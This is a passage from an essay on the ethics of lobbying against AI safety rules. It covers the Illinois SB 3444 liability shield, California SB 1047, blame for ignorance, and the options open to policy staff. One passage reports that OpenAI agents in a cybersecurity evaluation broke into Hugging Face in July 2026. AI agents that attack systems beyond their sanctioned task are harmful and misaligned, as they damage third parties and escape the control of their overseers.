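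Reese's courtroom is an ideal, since many people who go to court can't afford a good lawyer, or any lawyer. Luban thinks that outside criminal trials, the best argument for the adversary system is only that no alternative is clearly better. That argument is too weak to excuse serious wrongs done for a client. Criminal defence has a stronger justification because it protects an individual against the power of the state. A company asking for a favourable law is in almost the opposite position, because it wants the state's power on its side. If the role defence is weak for a company's lawyer in a civil case, it should be even weaker for the company's lobbyist.

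Legislatures have some advantages over courts, however. A judge mostly relies on what the parties present, but legislators can call their own experts, delay a vote, rewrite a bill or repeal a law later. Opposition is also common. Baumgartner and colleagues found that rich organisations usually face other rich ones, although the study could count only the sides that took part. The people whom an AI accident would hurt don't know who they are yet, so they can't hire lobbyists.

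Lobbyists can therefore rely on others to correct them only in some disputes, and they can usually tell which. Clara can check the committee's witness list. If it includes the neighbours, the fire service and a rival factory, she has some reason to leave the other side of the argument to them, but she can't claim that somebody else will correct her if she is the only witness.

### Ostas's duty to seek just laws

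Ostas concludes from this comparison that a lobbyist, and the client she works for, must seek reasonably balanced and just laws. He argues that laws are backed by force, since the police may eventually come for a person who disobeys one. Using force against other people needs a justification, and private gain isn't one. A seller in a market may seek the highest price because buyers, unlike people subject to a law, are free to refuse.

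Ostas allows one-sided advocacy where all the affected groups have a fair hearing, in an open forum, before impartial officials. His examples are the public debates over drilling in Alaska and research on embryonic stem cells. He then imagines morticians who are the only people lobbying on the licensing rules for their trade. They could ask for needlessly high standards, which would keep out competitors and raise prices. He thinks this would be plainly wrong, because no other group is there to object and the legislature knows little about the subject.

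Thomas Susman, a Washington lobbyist and lawyer whom Ostas quotes, doubts that the common good gives a lobbyist a usable standard. He thinks it is for Congress to decide whether cheap electricity from a dam serves the common good better than an unspoiled river. Ostas accepts that people disagree about the common good but replies that it can guide a lobbyist without giving her certainty. The duty also demands less than Susman suggests. A lobbyist can honestly favour the dam, but she can't push for a law that she herself thinks has no justification beyond her client's profits.

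The argument from force doesn't seem to apply to lobbyists who want fewer rules. An opponent of SB 1047 was asking the state not to use force against developers, and might say that only the bill's supporters had something to justify. That reply works if the bill would merely burden people who endanger nobody. It works less well for Clara, because the courts currently enforce the neighbours' claims for compensation. Under her law, the courts would reject those claims, and the factory would keep money that it now owes the neighbours.

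Ostas's exception for open debates may be too generous. Suppose ten groups testify against Clara's immunity law, but she knows the committee's chairman owes the factory's owner a favour and will pass it anyway. Their testimony gives her no reason to think the result will be fair. Ostas also requires officials to be impartial, which few legislatures can guarantee.

### Profiting from market failures

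Joseph Heath argues in *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* (2014) that society lets companies pursue profit because competition usually leads them to produce what people want at low cost. This justification fails where markets fail, for example when a company can pass costs on to people who never agreed to bear them. Heath concludes that companies shouldn't profit from market failures, even if the law allows it, and shouldn't lobby against regulation designed to correct them.

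Suppose a developer can spend $5 million on a precaution that lowers the chance of a $2 billion accident from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The precaution prevents $10 million in expected damage, so it is worth the money. A developer that has to pay for accidents will take it, but one that the law protects from paying would save $5 million by skipping it and leave other people with an extra $10 million in expected losses. On Heath's view, a developer that lobbies for this protection is trying to profit from a market failure.

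Liability doesn't always produce the right result, however. If the developer is worth only $500 million, it can't lose more than that, so the precaution reduces its own expected losses by just $2.5 million and isn't worth buying. That is an argument for supplementing liability with compulsory insurance or safety rules. A defender of the shield could say that developers already receive only part of the benefit of their models, such as faster medical research, so making them pay for all the harm might leave society with too few good models. Economists recognise more generally that correcting one market failure while another remains can make things worse. A policy employee therefore can't use Heath's principle to determine whether a particular rule corrects a market failure or adds to one, although the principle does imply that she shouldn't judge the rule by its effect on profits.

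### Lobbying as self-protection

A company may also say that it lobbies only to protect itself. *Lobbying and Self-Defense* examines when this is a good defence. Like Ostas, the essay starts from the premise that coercion must be justified, and it argues that a wish to benefit by taking from others what they would not give up voluntarily can never justify it. On this view, lobbying for such benefits is morally equivalent to attacking the people who would lose, so they may lobby back in self-defence and others may lobby to defend them. If an importer asked the assembly to ban locally made fireworks so that it could raise prices, Clara would do nothing wrong by lobbying against the ban.

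This defence depends on who is attacking whom. A rule that makes the factory keep gunpowder away from houses costs the factory money, but it isn't an attack if the factory has no right to endanger the houses. Self-defence must also be proportionate. If two neighbours have filed absurd lawsuits, Clara may ask for a quicker way to dismiss such lawsuits, but not for a law that also bars justified ones.

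The comparison with an attack may also be too harsh. People who lose in a legislature have usually had some say through their representatives, while a mugger's victim has had none. Selfish lobbying can still be wrong, but it is more like arguing in bad faith at a meeting where everybody will have to live with the decision.

### What the right to petition settles

In the United States, the First Amendment protects free speech and the right "to petition the Government for a redress of grievances". Ostas explains that courts protect lobbying under a mixture of speech, association and petition rights. Courts would almost certainly strike down a law controlling what lobbyists may say, but the Supreme Court has upheld laws that make them disclose whom they work for.

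The protection extends to lobbying meant to damage competitors. In *Noerr* (1961), truckers sued railroads over a publicity campaign that had helped persuade the governor of Pennsylvania to veto a bill allowing heavier trucks. The railroads had paid for material that appeared to come from independent groups. The Supreme Court held that antitrust law did not apply to an attempt to influence government, even if the aim was to hurt the truckers. It applied the same principle in *Pennington* (1965), where a union and large mining companies had lobbied for wage rules that would hurt small mines. The resulting Noerr-Pennington doctrine does not protect sham petitioning, in which somebody uses the petitioning process to harass a competitor and doesn't care about the outcome.

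In *Noerr*, the Court ruled for the railroads even though it said that disguising the source of their material fell well short of accepted ethical standards. The judges were deciding what the state may punish, and there are good reasons to keep it from punishing selfish petitions, since officials could use that power against their critics. But those reasons don't show that the petitioner behaved well. People also have a legal right to vote for a candidate because of his looks, though it is an irresponsible way to vote.

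The right to petition is therefore a sound objection to fining or silencing a lobbyist, but not to the claim that she should have asked for something else.

### Illinois SB 3444

OpenAI's support for a liability shield in Illinois tests all these theories. State senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444 in February 2026. The original text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would have exempted developers of the most powerful models from liability for "critical harms" that they had not caused intentionally or recklessly, provided they published a safety protocol and a report on each model and had followed the protocol before release.

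Critical harm meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. It had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that acted without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. The shield covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations or at a computing cost above $100 million. California's SB 1047 used the same two thresholds but required a model to exceed both, so the Illinois shield could have covered more models than the California duties.

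The shield would mainly have protected developers from claims of negligence, meaning failure to take reasonable care. The size threshold made this stranger, because the shield would have covered only the larger harms. If a developer's carelessness helped someone make a chemical weapon, the victims could have sued if it injured 99 people but not if it injured 100.

The public would have received rather little in return for this protection. The protocol had to include only a high-level summary of the developer's tests and safeguards, with redactions for trade secrets. A developer had to explain whether it used outside testers, but it did not have to use any. It could skip both documents if it did not expect a model to differ materially in capabilities or risk from one it had already evaluated. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by accepting the EU's code of practice or by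 giving a federal agency access to its models for evaluation, which might have been the bill's most useful feature. The Act would have lapsed if the federal government adopted overlapping requirements.

Publishing was also only a condition of the shield, so a developer that published nothing would have lost its immunity but broken no rule in the bill. Removing only the shield would have left the publication requirements with no effect.

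Caitlin Niedermeyer, a member of OpenAI's global affairs team, testified in favour of the bill. According to PPC Land (2026), citing WIRED, she warned of a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements" and said state laws could work if they helped align the states with federal rules. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company supported "approaches like this" because they reduced the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology.

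Anthropic opposed the bill. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reports that Cesar Fernandez, who runs the company's relations with state and local governments, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that people harmed by highly dangerous activities don't usually have to prove intent or recklessness. US law on nuclear accidents, for example, makes companies pay regardless of fault and spreads the cost through a shared insurance pool, which paid about $71 million after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI suggested compulsory insurance for AI developers too. Senator Cunningham himself said it was "highly unlikely" that the final bill would include sweeping relief from liability.

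In May, Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in written testimony that OpenAI did not support the shield. *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) reproduces a Transformer report that quotes her explanation. She wrote that OpenAI had backed SB 3444 because it contributed to a coordinated approach to safety, but had been "silent" about the shield. Some people had taken this silence for an endorsement. She disavowed only the shield, but the Senate sent the whole bill back to its Assignments Committee on 22 May (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*).

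OpenAI also endorsed SB 315, which Anthropic had supported when it was numbered SB 3261. The bill passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. According to the National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, Illinois became the first state to require yearly independent audits of large AI developers. The audit duty applies from 2028 to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. They will also have to report serious incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

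According to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*, TechNet, a trade association, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. That is a fair concern about a new kind of audit, though legislators clarified the auditors' qualifications and what an audit should include. The attorney general can seek up to $3 million per violation. The law does not give private citizens a new right to sue, but this is very different from the immunity in SB 3444, which would have taken away claims victims might already have.

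### Judging the testimony

Nothing published shows who at OpenAI chose its position on SB 3444, so these theories can be used to assess the testimony but not to settle how much blame Niedermeyer personally deserves. The shield never became law, so it harmed nobody, but supporting it could still have been wrong.

The simple role defence holds that Niedermeyer did nothing wrong, because she spoke lawfully for her employer and left the decision to the legislature. Ostas permits one-sided advocacy in an open contest, and the debate over the bill soon came close to one, with prominent opponents including Anthropic and the safety group Secure AI. But Munis dates Anthropic's public opposition to about a week after WIRED reported the testimony. If Niedermeyer had no reason to expect serious opposition when she testified, Ostas would require her to believe that the bill was reasonably balanced. She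 might have believed this about the publication requirements, but OpenAI's later statement makes it hard to say she believed it about the shield.

Applbaum would give little weight to the distinction between supporting a bill and staying silent on its central clause. Someone who asks a legislature to pass a bill is asking for everything in it, unless she says otherwise. Niedermeyer could reply that witnesses often support an early draft expecting legislators to amend it, and Cunningham did expect amendments. That is reasonable, but a witness who wants a clause removed normally says so.

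On Luban's account, the defence is weakest in the step from the duty to the act. Legislatures benefit from hearing what companies know, and this may justify having corporate witnesses who are loyal to their employers. But it doesn't justify silence about the provision with the greatest consequences for the public, because that silence doesn't help legislators decide.

Heath's view is the least favourable to the April testimony. A shield against negligence claims lets developers keep the gains from taking risks while other people bear the losses. On this view, OpenAI should not have supported the bill with the shield in it, and it could not give its employee a permission it didn't have. By the same standard, endorsing SB 315 was right if the audits make developers take precautions that are worth their cost. The revenue threshold also makes it hard to use the law to keep small competitors out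 of the market.

*Lobbying and Self-Defense* would condemn the shield for a similar reason, because it would have benefited developers at the expense of future victims. Anthropic's opposition could count as defending those victims, even if the company also had commercial reasons. Supporting a narrower bill against baseless lawsuits could have been legitimate self-protection for OpenAI. If companies have no moral right to lobby, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic could appeal to one, and which of them was arguing for the better law would still depend on the merits of the two bills.

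Niedermeyer could have met most of these objections in April by supporting the publication requirements while asking the committee to make them binding and remove the shield. Her written testimony in May and the endorsement of SB 315 did much the same about five weeks after WIRED's report, when the bill had already drawn heavy criticism.

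## What policy staff know, decide and can refuse

A witness who states her employer's position may not have chosen it and may not know what the company's engineers know. Either can reduce her blame, because blame usually requires knowledge and control.

### Three lobbyists and a dam

A mining company keeps poisonous waste water behind an earth dam above a village. A provincial assembly is considering a bill that would require an independent engineer to inspect the dam twice a year. Ivan, Marta and Tess lobby against it for the company. Ivan thinks the dam is sound. Marta thinks it might well burst, but she also thinks that the weakness lies too deep for inspectors to find and that a clean certificate would give the villagers false confidence. Tess thinks the dam might burst and that inspectors would probably notice in time. The bill fails, and the next year the dam bursts and kills forty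 people because of a leak that an inspection would have found.

Tess can't plead ignorance. She might still have a justification, for instance if she expected the bill's defeat to lead quickly to a better one, but wanting to keep her job is a poor reason to risk forty lives. Saying that she only believed the inspections would work, and didn't know it, doesn't help her either. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* describes a plausible argument that someone who believes an act is wrong has no excuse just because her belief falls short of knowledge. A lobbyist who thinks a safety rule will help isn't excused by the point, often made by lobbyists, that nobody can be certain it will.

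Marta was mistaken, but if she had good reasons for her view, she did nothing wrong by opposing the inspections. But her fear for the village gives her duties that Ivan doesn't have. She can't tell the assembly that the dam is safe, and she ought to look for a precaution that would work, such as sensors inside the wall. If she dismisses every proposal as useless and never suggests one of her own, her colleagues may reasonably suspect that she believes this because it is convenient.

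Ivan seems the most innocent, but that depends on why he thinks the dam is sound. Suppose the company's engineers estimate a 10 per cent chance that it will burst in the next decade. Ivan considers them alarmists and gives them only a 20 per cent chance of being right. Even if he thinks there is no risk if they are wrong, his own estimate has to be 2 per cent (0.2 × 0.1). He can honestly tell the assembly that the dam is probably sound, but not that the risk is negligible.

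### When ignorance is itself blameworthy

Now suppose Ivan never opened the engineers' report. Not knowing often excuses people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* discusses John, who presses a button without knowing what it does to Mary. He is normally not to blame for the result, but most philosophers think his ignorance doesn't excuse him if he is to blame for it.

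In *Culpability and Ignorance*, Rosen (2003) generalizes this thought into the principle that a person is culpable for acting from ignorance only if he is culpable for the ignorance. Rosen had stressed in an earlier note, *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance* (1999), that an act can be wrong even if the agent is not to blame, as when a kleptomaniac takes a chocolate bar. So Ivan may have done wrong by opposing the inspections and still not deserve blame for it.

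Gideon Rosen concludes from his principle that outsiders are rarely entitled to be confident that anyone is blameworthy. On his view, Ivan is to blame for his ignorance only if he neglected a duty to inquire, for example by not asking questions he should have asked. But perhaps Ivan left the report unread because he sincerely thought that lobbyists didn't need to read engineering reports. In that case his neglect also came from ignorance, and he is to blame for the neglect only if he is to blame for that ignorance. We can stop tracing his blame back only when we find something he did while knowing he shouldn't. Philosophers call this akrasia, or acting against one's own better judgement, and outsiders can rarely identify when it happened.

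He applies the principle to moral ignorance too. An ancient slave owner did something terrible, but if everyone around him took slavery for granted, he may not be to blame for failing to see that it was wrong. A lobbyist who sincerely believes that loyalty to a client permits anything can hardly use the same excuse, because lobbyists disagree openly about how far loyalty goes, and some of their own ethical codes mention the common good.

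William FitzPatrick rejects the sceptical conclusion in *Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance*. He argues that people can be to blame for their ignorance without akrasia at any point, because some failures to inquire come from vices that they exercise voluntarily. On this view, Ivan is to blame if he ignored the report out of contempt for engineers and could easily have read it, even though he never thought he was doing anything wrong. Akrasia may also be more common than Rosen suggests. Most people have put off reading a document that they knew they ought to read. A lobbyist who asks the engineers to stop copying him in, so that he can truthfully say he never saw the report, is knowingly keeping himself ignorant.

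Alexander Guerrero (2007) argues against the principle itself in *Don't Know, Don't Kill*. He offers a counterexample to the part about moral ignorance and defends a rule of caution. Roughly, someone who knows that she doesn't know whether a creature matters morally should not kill it unless she has a weighty reason. Her uncertainty may be nobody's fault, but she is to blame if she acts as though the question were settled.

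Guerrero's rule is about killing, so applying it to lobbying takes some care. Safety rules can cause deaths as well as prevent them, so being cautious doesn't always mean supporting a safety rule, but it does mean finding out more before acting. Ivan works in the same building as the engineers and could easily have spent an afternoon reading their report.

### What AI company staff could have known

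People who lobbied on SB 1047 had at least heard that AI might be dangerous. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for the June hearing, *SB 1047* (2024), opens with a warning from current and former employees of leading AI companies. The risks they listed included the loss of control of autonomous systems, "potentially resulting in human extinction". But independent experts disagreed about the bill, and the models it covered did not exist yet, so a lobbyist who looked into the matter in the summer of 2024 could still have concluded in good faith that the risk was small.

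That conclusion became harder to defend two years later, especially at OpenAI. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Fortune (2026) questioned OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, about the break-in that month. It was common knowledge by August, when the research organisation METR reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. On 1 September, OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was its first to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its own safety framework. Two days later, the lead sponsors of three state safety laws called the summer's incidents a "warning shot" in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026).

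An OpenAI lobbyist who told a legislator after that summer that AI systems acting outside human control were pure speculation could not plead ignorance, because she should have read her own company's reports. The incident doesn't show that people who opposed SB 1047 in 2024 should have expected it, and it was far less serious than the mass casualties the bill was meant to prevent.

Policy staff also learn more from it about the danger than about which rule would help, so Marta's kind of opposition is still possible. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to OpenAI's technical report. A reporting deadline is of little use while a company doesn't know it has an incident to report. A duty to monitor its agents might have helped more. Lehane (2026) asked for both duties that September in *The AI policy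 window is open. We need to act*.

### Who sets the position and who can change it

Suppose the mining company's campaign also involves a policy chief, a junior analyst, a hydrologist in the research department and an outside consultant. None of the lobbyists chose to oppose the bill.

| Role | Part in setting the position | What she can change |
|---|---|---|
| Policy chief | Chooses it, or recommends it to the chief executive | The position itself |
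| Registered lobbyist | Advises on what legislators will accept | Her own statements, and often which requests to give up |
| Junior analyst | Usually none | The accuracy of her memos |
| Researcher | None, and may not know how others use her work | Her findings, and whether she objects to their misuse |
| Outside consultant | Little | Whether he keeps the client |

The policy chief can rarely excuse herself by saying she was following orders. If the chief executive overruled her, she had a better chance than anyone else in the department to argue back, and she can probably afford to resign. She also decides what her staff find out. If she never asks the engineers to brief the lobbyists, she is partly to blame for Ivan's ignorance.

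A lobbyist has more discretion than her job description suggests. When an assembly member offers to accept one of the company's four amendments, the lobbyist may have to say on the spot which one matters most. The company wants all four, so its general position doesn't explain her choice if she picks the amendment that removes inspections over the one that simplifies the forms.

A junior analyst has very little power over the position but a good deal over which facts the chief sees. If she writes a paragraph about the leak and the chief deletes it, the chief is responsible for the deletion. But if she leaves it out because she guesses that the chief won't like it, she is responsible for the omission, and the chief may never know that anything was left out. The consultant probably knows least about the dam, so he has a better excuse of ignorance than the analyst. But he has less excuse for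 giving in to pressure, because he has twelve clients, and dropping one would hurt him much less than losing her only job would hurt her.

The hydrologist's position is different. She found that the dam is safe in dry years and dangerous in wet ones, but the company tells the assembly only about the dry years. The first time this happens, she has done nothing wrong. If she finds out and says nothing while the company keeps using her name, she is knowingly helping to mislead the assembly.

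OpenAI's economists have faced a milder version of this problem. Tom Cunningham left the company's economic research team in September 2025. He wrote in a farewell message that the team was torn between serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, which relays a WIRED article. Particle News adds that four people told WIRED that OpenAI had become more guarded about releasing studies of AI's economic downsides, and that at least two members of the team had resigned. METR's staff page *Tom Cunningham* confirms that he held the OpenAI post and moved to METR.

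OpenAI replied that its economic research had expanded under its chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, and remained rigorous. After Cunningham left, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, wrote in a memo that the company should build solutions as well as identify problems. That is a fair aim for a company, but it leaves open whether the team may publish findings about a problem that has no solution yet.

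OpenAI's economists report to Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, and OpenAI (2024) filed its announcement of Chatterji's appointment under "Global Affairs". This is a reason for concern, because the executive who needs favourable evidence for legislators also oversees the people who produce some of it. The published accounts don't show that OpenAI misused a particular finding of Cunningham's, and he studied the economy, not catastrophic risk. Still, a researcher joining such a team has reason to ask beforehand who decides what she may publish.

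### Ways to object, and what they cost

A lobbyist who misleads someone, even by accident, should at least correct the record. If Ivan told a committee that the dam was sound and then reads the report, he should tell the committee what it says before the vote. This may annoy his employer, but he doesn't have to change sides, and he keeps the committee's trust, which he will need for the next bill. OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer did something similar in May 2026 when she told the Illinois Senate in writing that the company did not support the liability shield in SB 3444.

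Objecting internally is usually riskier than it should be, because the people who hear the complaint also decide promotions. It is safer to ask hard questions in a crowded meeting than alone. Fortune (2024) reports that Sam Altman had rebuked even a member of OpenAI's board, Helen Toner, for co-writing a paper on AI safety that implicitly criticised the company. By 2026 employees were criticising its lobbying more openly. One employee told Transformer about a tense meeting that May at which staff pressed Lehane to clarify OpenAI's relationship with the super PAC Leading the Future. They had also complained to his team about some of the company's own policy actions.

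A lobbyist can also decline an assignment. If Tess asks to work on road tolls instead, the company will probably give the dam bill to somebody else, but she will no longer contribute to a campaign she thinks will get people killed. She may lose a promotion over it. This option suits large teams with several bills to cover, but not a policy chief, who would still be in charge of the people doing the work.

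Resigning costs a salary and, at an AI company, perhaps a fortune in shares. Some people resign for reasons other than protest. Brundage wrote in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* (2024) that he wanted more freedom to publish and more independence for policy research, but he still called OpenAI an exciting place for many kinds of work. The Markup (2024) recounts Vox's finding that OpenAI had made departing staff choose between signing agreements not to disparage the company and forfeiting stock options worth up to millions of dollars. OpenAI said in May 2024 that it was dropping the practice. Under terms like these, a lobbyist could resign but not tell a legislator why.

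Daniel Kokotajlo is unusual among OpenAI's public critics because he had worked on policy there. On 23 August 2024, two days after Kwon's letter opposing SB 1047, Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024) published a reply, which Kokotajlo signed as a "Former OpenAI Member of Policy Staff". They accused OpenAI of choosing to "fearmonger and offer excuses", and contrasted it with Anthropic, which had negotiated over the bill's details.

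Speaking publicly is riskier for people who still work at the company. On 9 September 2024, while the bill awaited Governor Newsom's decision, about 120 current and former employees of AI companies urged its adoption, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). They wrote that it was "feasible and appropriate" for developers to test whether their models could cause severe harm. Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* counts 113 signatories and cites a San Francisco Standard breakdown showing that 37 of them then worked for companies opposing the bill: 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta. They were a tiny share of those companies' staff, but they gave Newsom an inside view that the companies' lobbyists had not. He vetoed the bill on 29 September.

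The law protects some of these critics. SB 1047 would have let employees report a model capable of critical harm to the Attorney General or the labour commissioner. Its successor, SB 53, protects those who report what the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection calls "certain risks or noncompliance". That would probably cover an engineer who reports a dangerous model, but it might not cover a lobbyist who reveals only that her company's testimony left out an inconvenient study.

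Employees can also give their own money to political groups that favour stricter AI rules. Seven current OpenAI employees gave more than $215,000 to one such super PAC, Guardrails Alliance, according to *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026). One of them, the research engineer Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, gave $200,000 of that, and another $200,000 to a group supporting Alex Bores. He told WIRED that his four years of safety research could go to waste unless it led to rules that hold companies accountable. Two alignment researchers, Julie Steele and Jason Wolfe, gave $5,000 each.

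The employees' gifts to Guardrails amounted to less than 1 per cent of the $25 million that Brockman and his wife had already given to Leading the Future. Sneha Revanur, who runs the advocacy group Encode, told Fearn that the donations suggested employees felt able to "criticize and even flatly oppose" their leaders. OpenAI says its policy allows employees to donate in a personal capacity. But the identified donors work on research, not lobbying. If Tess gave a tenth of her salary to the villagers' campaign and spent her working days working against it, the donation would do some good, but she would still be helping to defeat a bill she thought would save lives.

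### Does staying inside moderate a company?

People who stay in a job they have doubts about often say their replacement would be worse. The best evidence that employees can change a company's political conduct without leaving comes from OpenAI, and much of it dates from 2026.

*How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) draws on OpenAI's internal Slack messages. On 1 June, Kwon gave employees a preview of the statement in which OpenAI distanced itself from Leading the Future. Emarat Al Youm's *خوفاً من نزوح الكفاءات إلى "أنثروبيك* (2026), which summarises the same messages, says staff had warned management that Brockman's support for the super PAC was damaging the company's reputation and could drive talented people to Anthropic. Brockman's stated reason for dropping his second $25 million gift, that the group kept reflecting on the company, closely matched their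 complaints. Employees therefore probably influenced his decision, though it concerned his private donation, not the company's position on any bill.

Their influence on the Illinois bills is less certain. Transformer reports that in the weeks after employees expressed disappointment about SB 3444, OpenAI dropped its support for the bill and endorsed SB 315, which includes compulsory audits. But Anthropic had also attacked SB 3444, and the bill's sponsor expected to remove the shield anyway. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* (2026) suggests another reason for the change. It describes Lehane's "reverse federalism" as a "backup strategy" for the industry's failing push in Congress, and endorsing SB 315 would have served that strategy even if no employee had complained.

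Other efforts failed. Fifteen OpenAI employees signed the letter supporting SB 1047, but the company didn't drop its opposition, and Cunningham left because he was unhappy with the limits on his team's research. The public record is also a poor sample, because people outside a company usually don't hear when an analyst talks her manager out of a bad amendment, or tries to and is ignored.

The protesters who got results had bargaining power that most policy staff lack. Zhao Li, who studies corporate politics at New York University, told Mission Local that AI employees "command quite a bit of power in the labor market" because their talent is hard to replace. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that complaints carry more weight when the people making them could leave, as the warning about Anthropic illustrates. A company that would struggle to replace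 a leading researcher may have a hundred applicants for a junior post in government affairs.

Even a lobbyist who moderates her employer can do more harm than good by staying. Suppose the dam bill comes back the following year. It has a 60 per cent chance of passing if the company drops its opposition. If the company keeps fighting, the chance is 40 per cent with an average lobbyist and 37 per cent with Tess, who is very good. If she stays at the company, there is a 10 per cent chance that she will persuade it to drop its opposition. If she leaves, the chance that it will do so is 2 per cent.

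| What Tess does | Chance that the company drops its opposition | Chance that the bill passes |
|---|---|---|
| Stays and lobbies against the bill | 10% | 39.3% |
| Resigns | 2% | 40.4% |
| Stays but declines the assignment | 10% | 42.0% |

The first result is 0.10 × 60 + 0.90 × 37. Tess makes the company five times as likely to change its mind, yet the bill would have a better chance if she left, because nine times out of ten the company doesn't change its mind and she uses her skill against the bill. She does most good by staying and refusing this one job, provided that the company neither sacks her nor stops listening to her. All these numbers are invented, and the order of the first two rows depends on how good Tess is at lobbying. If she lowered the bill's chance only to 39 per cent, staying to lobby would beat resigning, by 41.1 per cent to 40.4. But someone who stays to moderate her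 employer also has to consider the effects of the work she does for it in the meantime.

A policy staffer who says she stays to moderate the company from within can check that claim against experience. If she has been doing this for three years, she should be able to name an amendment the company dropped or a sentence it corrected because of her. If she can't, she should at least doubt that this is why she stays.

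### Supporting stronger rules later

By September 2026 OpenAI was asking for much more regulation than it had two years earlier. Lehane called for mandatory national safety requirements for the few companies building the most capable systems, with testing, independent assessment and incident reporting. He also endorsed four California bills, on bodies that assess AI risks, on AI auditors, on children's use of companion chatbots and on screening orders for synthetic genes. "Some of these bills we did not endorse in the past", he wrote, explaining that OpenAI had reconsidered because AI capabilities had recently jumped.

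Later support can't change what someone knew when she opposed an earlier rule. A man who carelessly breaks his neighbour's window and pays for it the next day owes his neighbour less, but he was just as careless. Even if Tess spent the year after the disaster campaigning for inspections, as she should, forty people would still be dead because of a campaign that she had thought wrong at the time. If she had started before the dam burst and succeeded, she might have prevented those deaths.

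If a company supports a rule as soon as new evidence appears, its earlier doubts were more likely to have been sincere. Lehane's explanation amounts to saying that OpenAI's views changed with the facts. If that is true, the company has little to make up for. But the same explanation would be a weak defence of anyone who opposed SB 1047 on the grounds that the models of 2024 were harmless, since the bill was written for more capable models that had yet to appear.

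OpenAI's own objection to SB 1047 was different. In 2024, Kwon wanted the federal government to act instead of California, although Congress had not yet done so. Lehane now wants states to "fill the vacuum" until Congress acts, which is close to Senator Wiener's reply to Kwon at the time.

The value of the new position also depends on how much the rules OpenAI supports would burden it. All four California bills had already passed the legislature. The one on gene synthesis would bind firms that make DNA, not AI developers, but the one on chatbots would impose real duties on companies like OpenAI. National requirements could burden it heavily. Lehane wrote that harmonising the rules "does not mean freezing requirements in place", but he did not commit OpenAI to a federal minimum that would leave stricter state laws standing. If its lobbyists later asked Congress for a weak standard that overrode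 those laws, they would undo much of what he offered. Nathan Calvin, who had fought OpenAI over SB 1047 and SB 53, nevertheless told Politico that he was pleasantly surprised by its support for the Illinois audits.

OpenAI's change of position doesn't clear everyone who worked on the old one. The state lobbyists it hired that September have nothing to make up for. An employee deserves some credit for the change if they argued for it from the start, but not if they fought it until the announcement. If Ivan told a committee that the dam was sound, he still owes its members a correction after the company starts paying for inspections.

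## Is lobbying against oversight worse than building the systems?

An engineer at an AI company makes its models more capable, and a lobbyist at the same company tries to stop legislators from regulating them. If one of the models causes a disaster, people may ask which of the two did more to bring it about and which deserves more blame. The answers can differ because blame depends partly on motive, and someone acting in good faith can add more to a risk than someone acting out of greed.

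The comparison is mostly with capabilities work, which makes models more powerful, for instance by training larger ones or improving training methods. Safety researchers and security staff also do technical work, but mostly to reduce the danger.

### Why lobbying might be worse

Careful companies test their models without a law, so a safety rule matters most for the careless ones. A lobbyist who gets an audit requirement deleted frees every careless company it would have covered, while an engineer who improves one company's model leaves its rivals' safety practices unchanged. But 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from a careers advice organisation, points out that progress at one company can also speed up others through leaks, shared research or a race to keep up. A federal ban on state AI laws probably affects more developers than almost any single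 improvement to a model, but an exemption written for one company doesn't.

The lobbyist also aims directly at having less oversight, whereas the engineer wants a better model and accepts some danger as a side effect. But neither aims at harm. Suppose a landlord takes down a smoke alarm because it keeps going off, and a fitter installs a stove that he knows is slightly faulty. Neither wants a fire, and how likely each has made one matters more than what he was aiming at. But the landlord removed the alarm on purpose, so he can't claim that he overlooked it. Similarly, a lobbyist can hardly say that she never considered what the rule was for, while an engineer who makes a model faster might never have thought about regulation.

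There are far fewer lobbyists than researchers. Issue One counted 324 federal lobbyists for six large companies in the second quarter of 2026, while one expert quoted in 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice* put the number of authors at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, at about 6,000 in 2021. If the two groups did equal harm in total, each lobbyist would account for about 18 times as much as each researcher. But the totals may not be equal, since a small group's total effect may also be small. Engineers also differ greatly in how much they contribute, and one who finds a way to train models at half the cost may do more than hundreds of colleagues.

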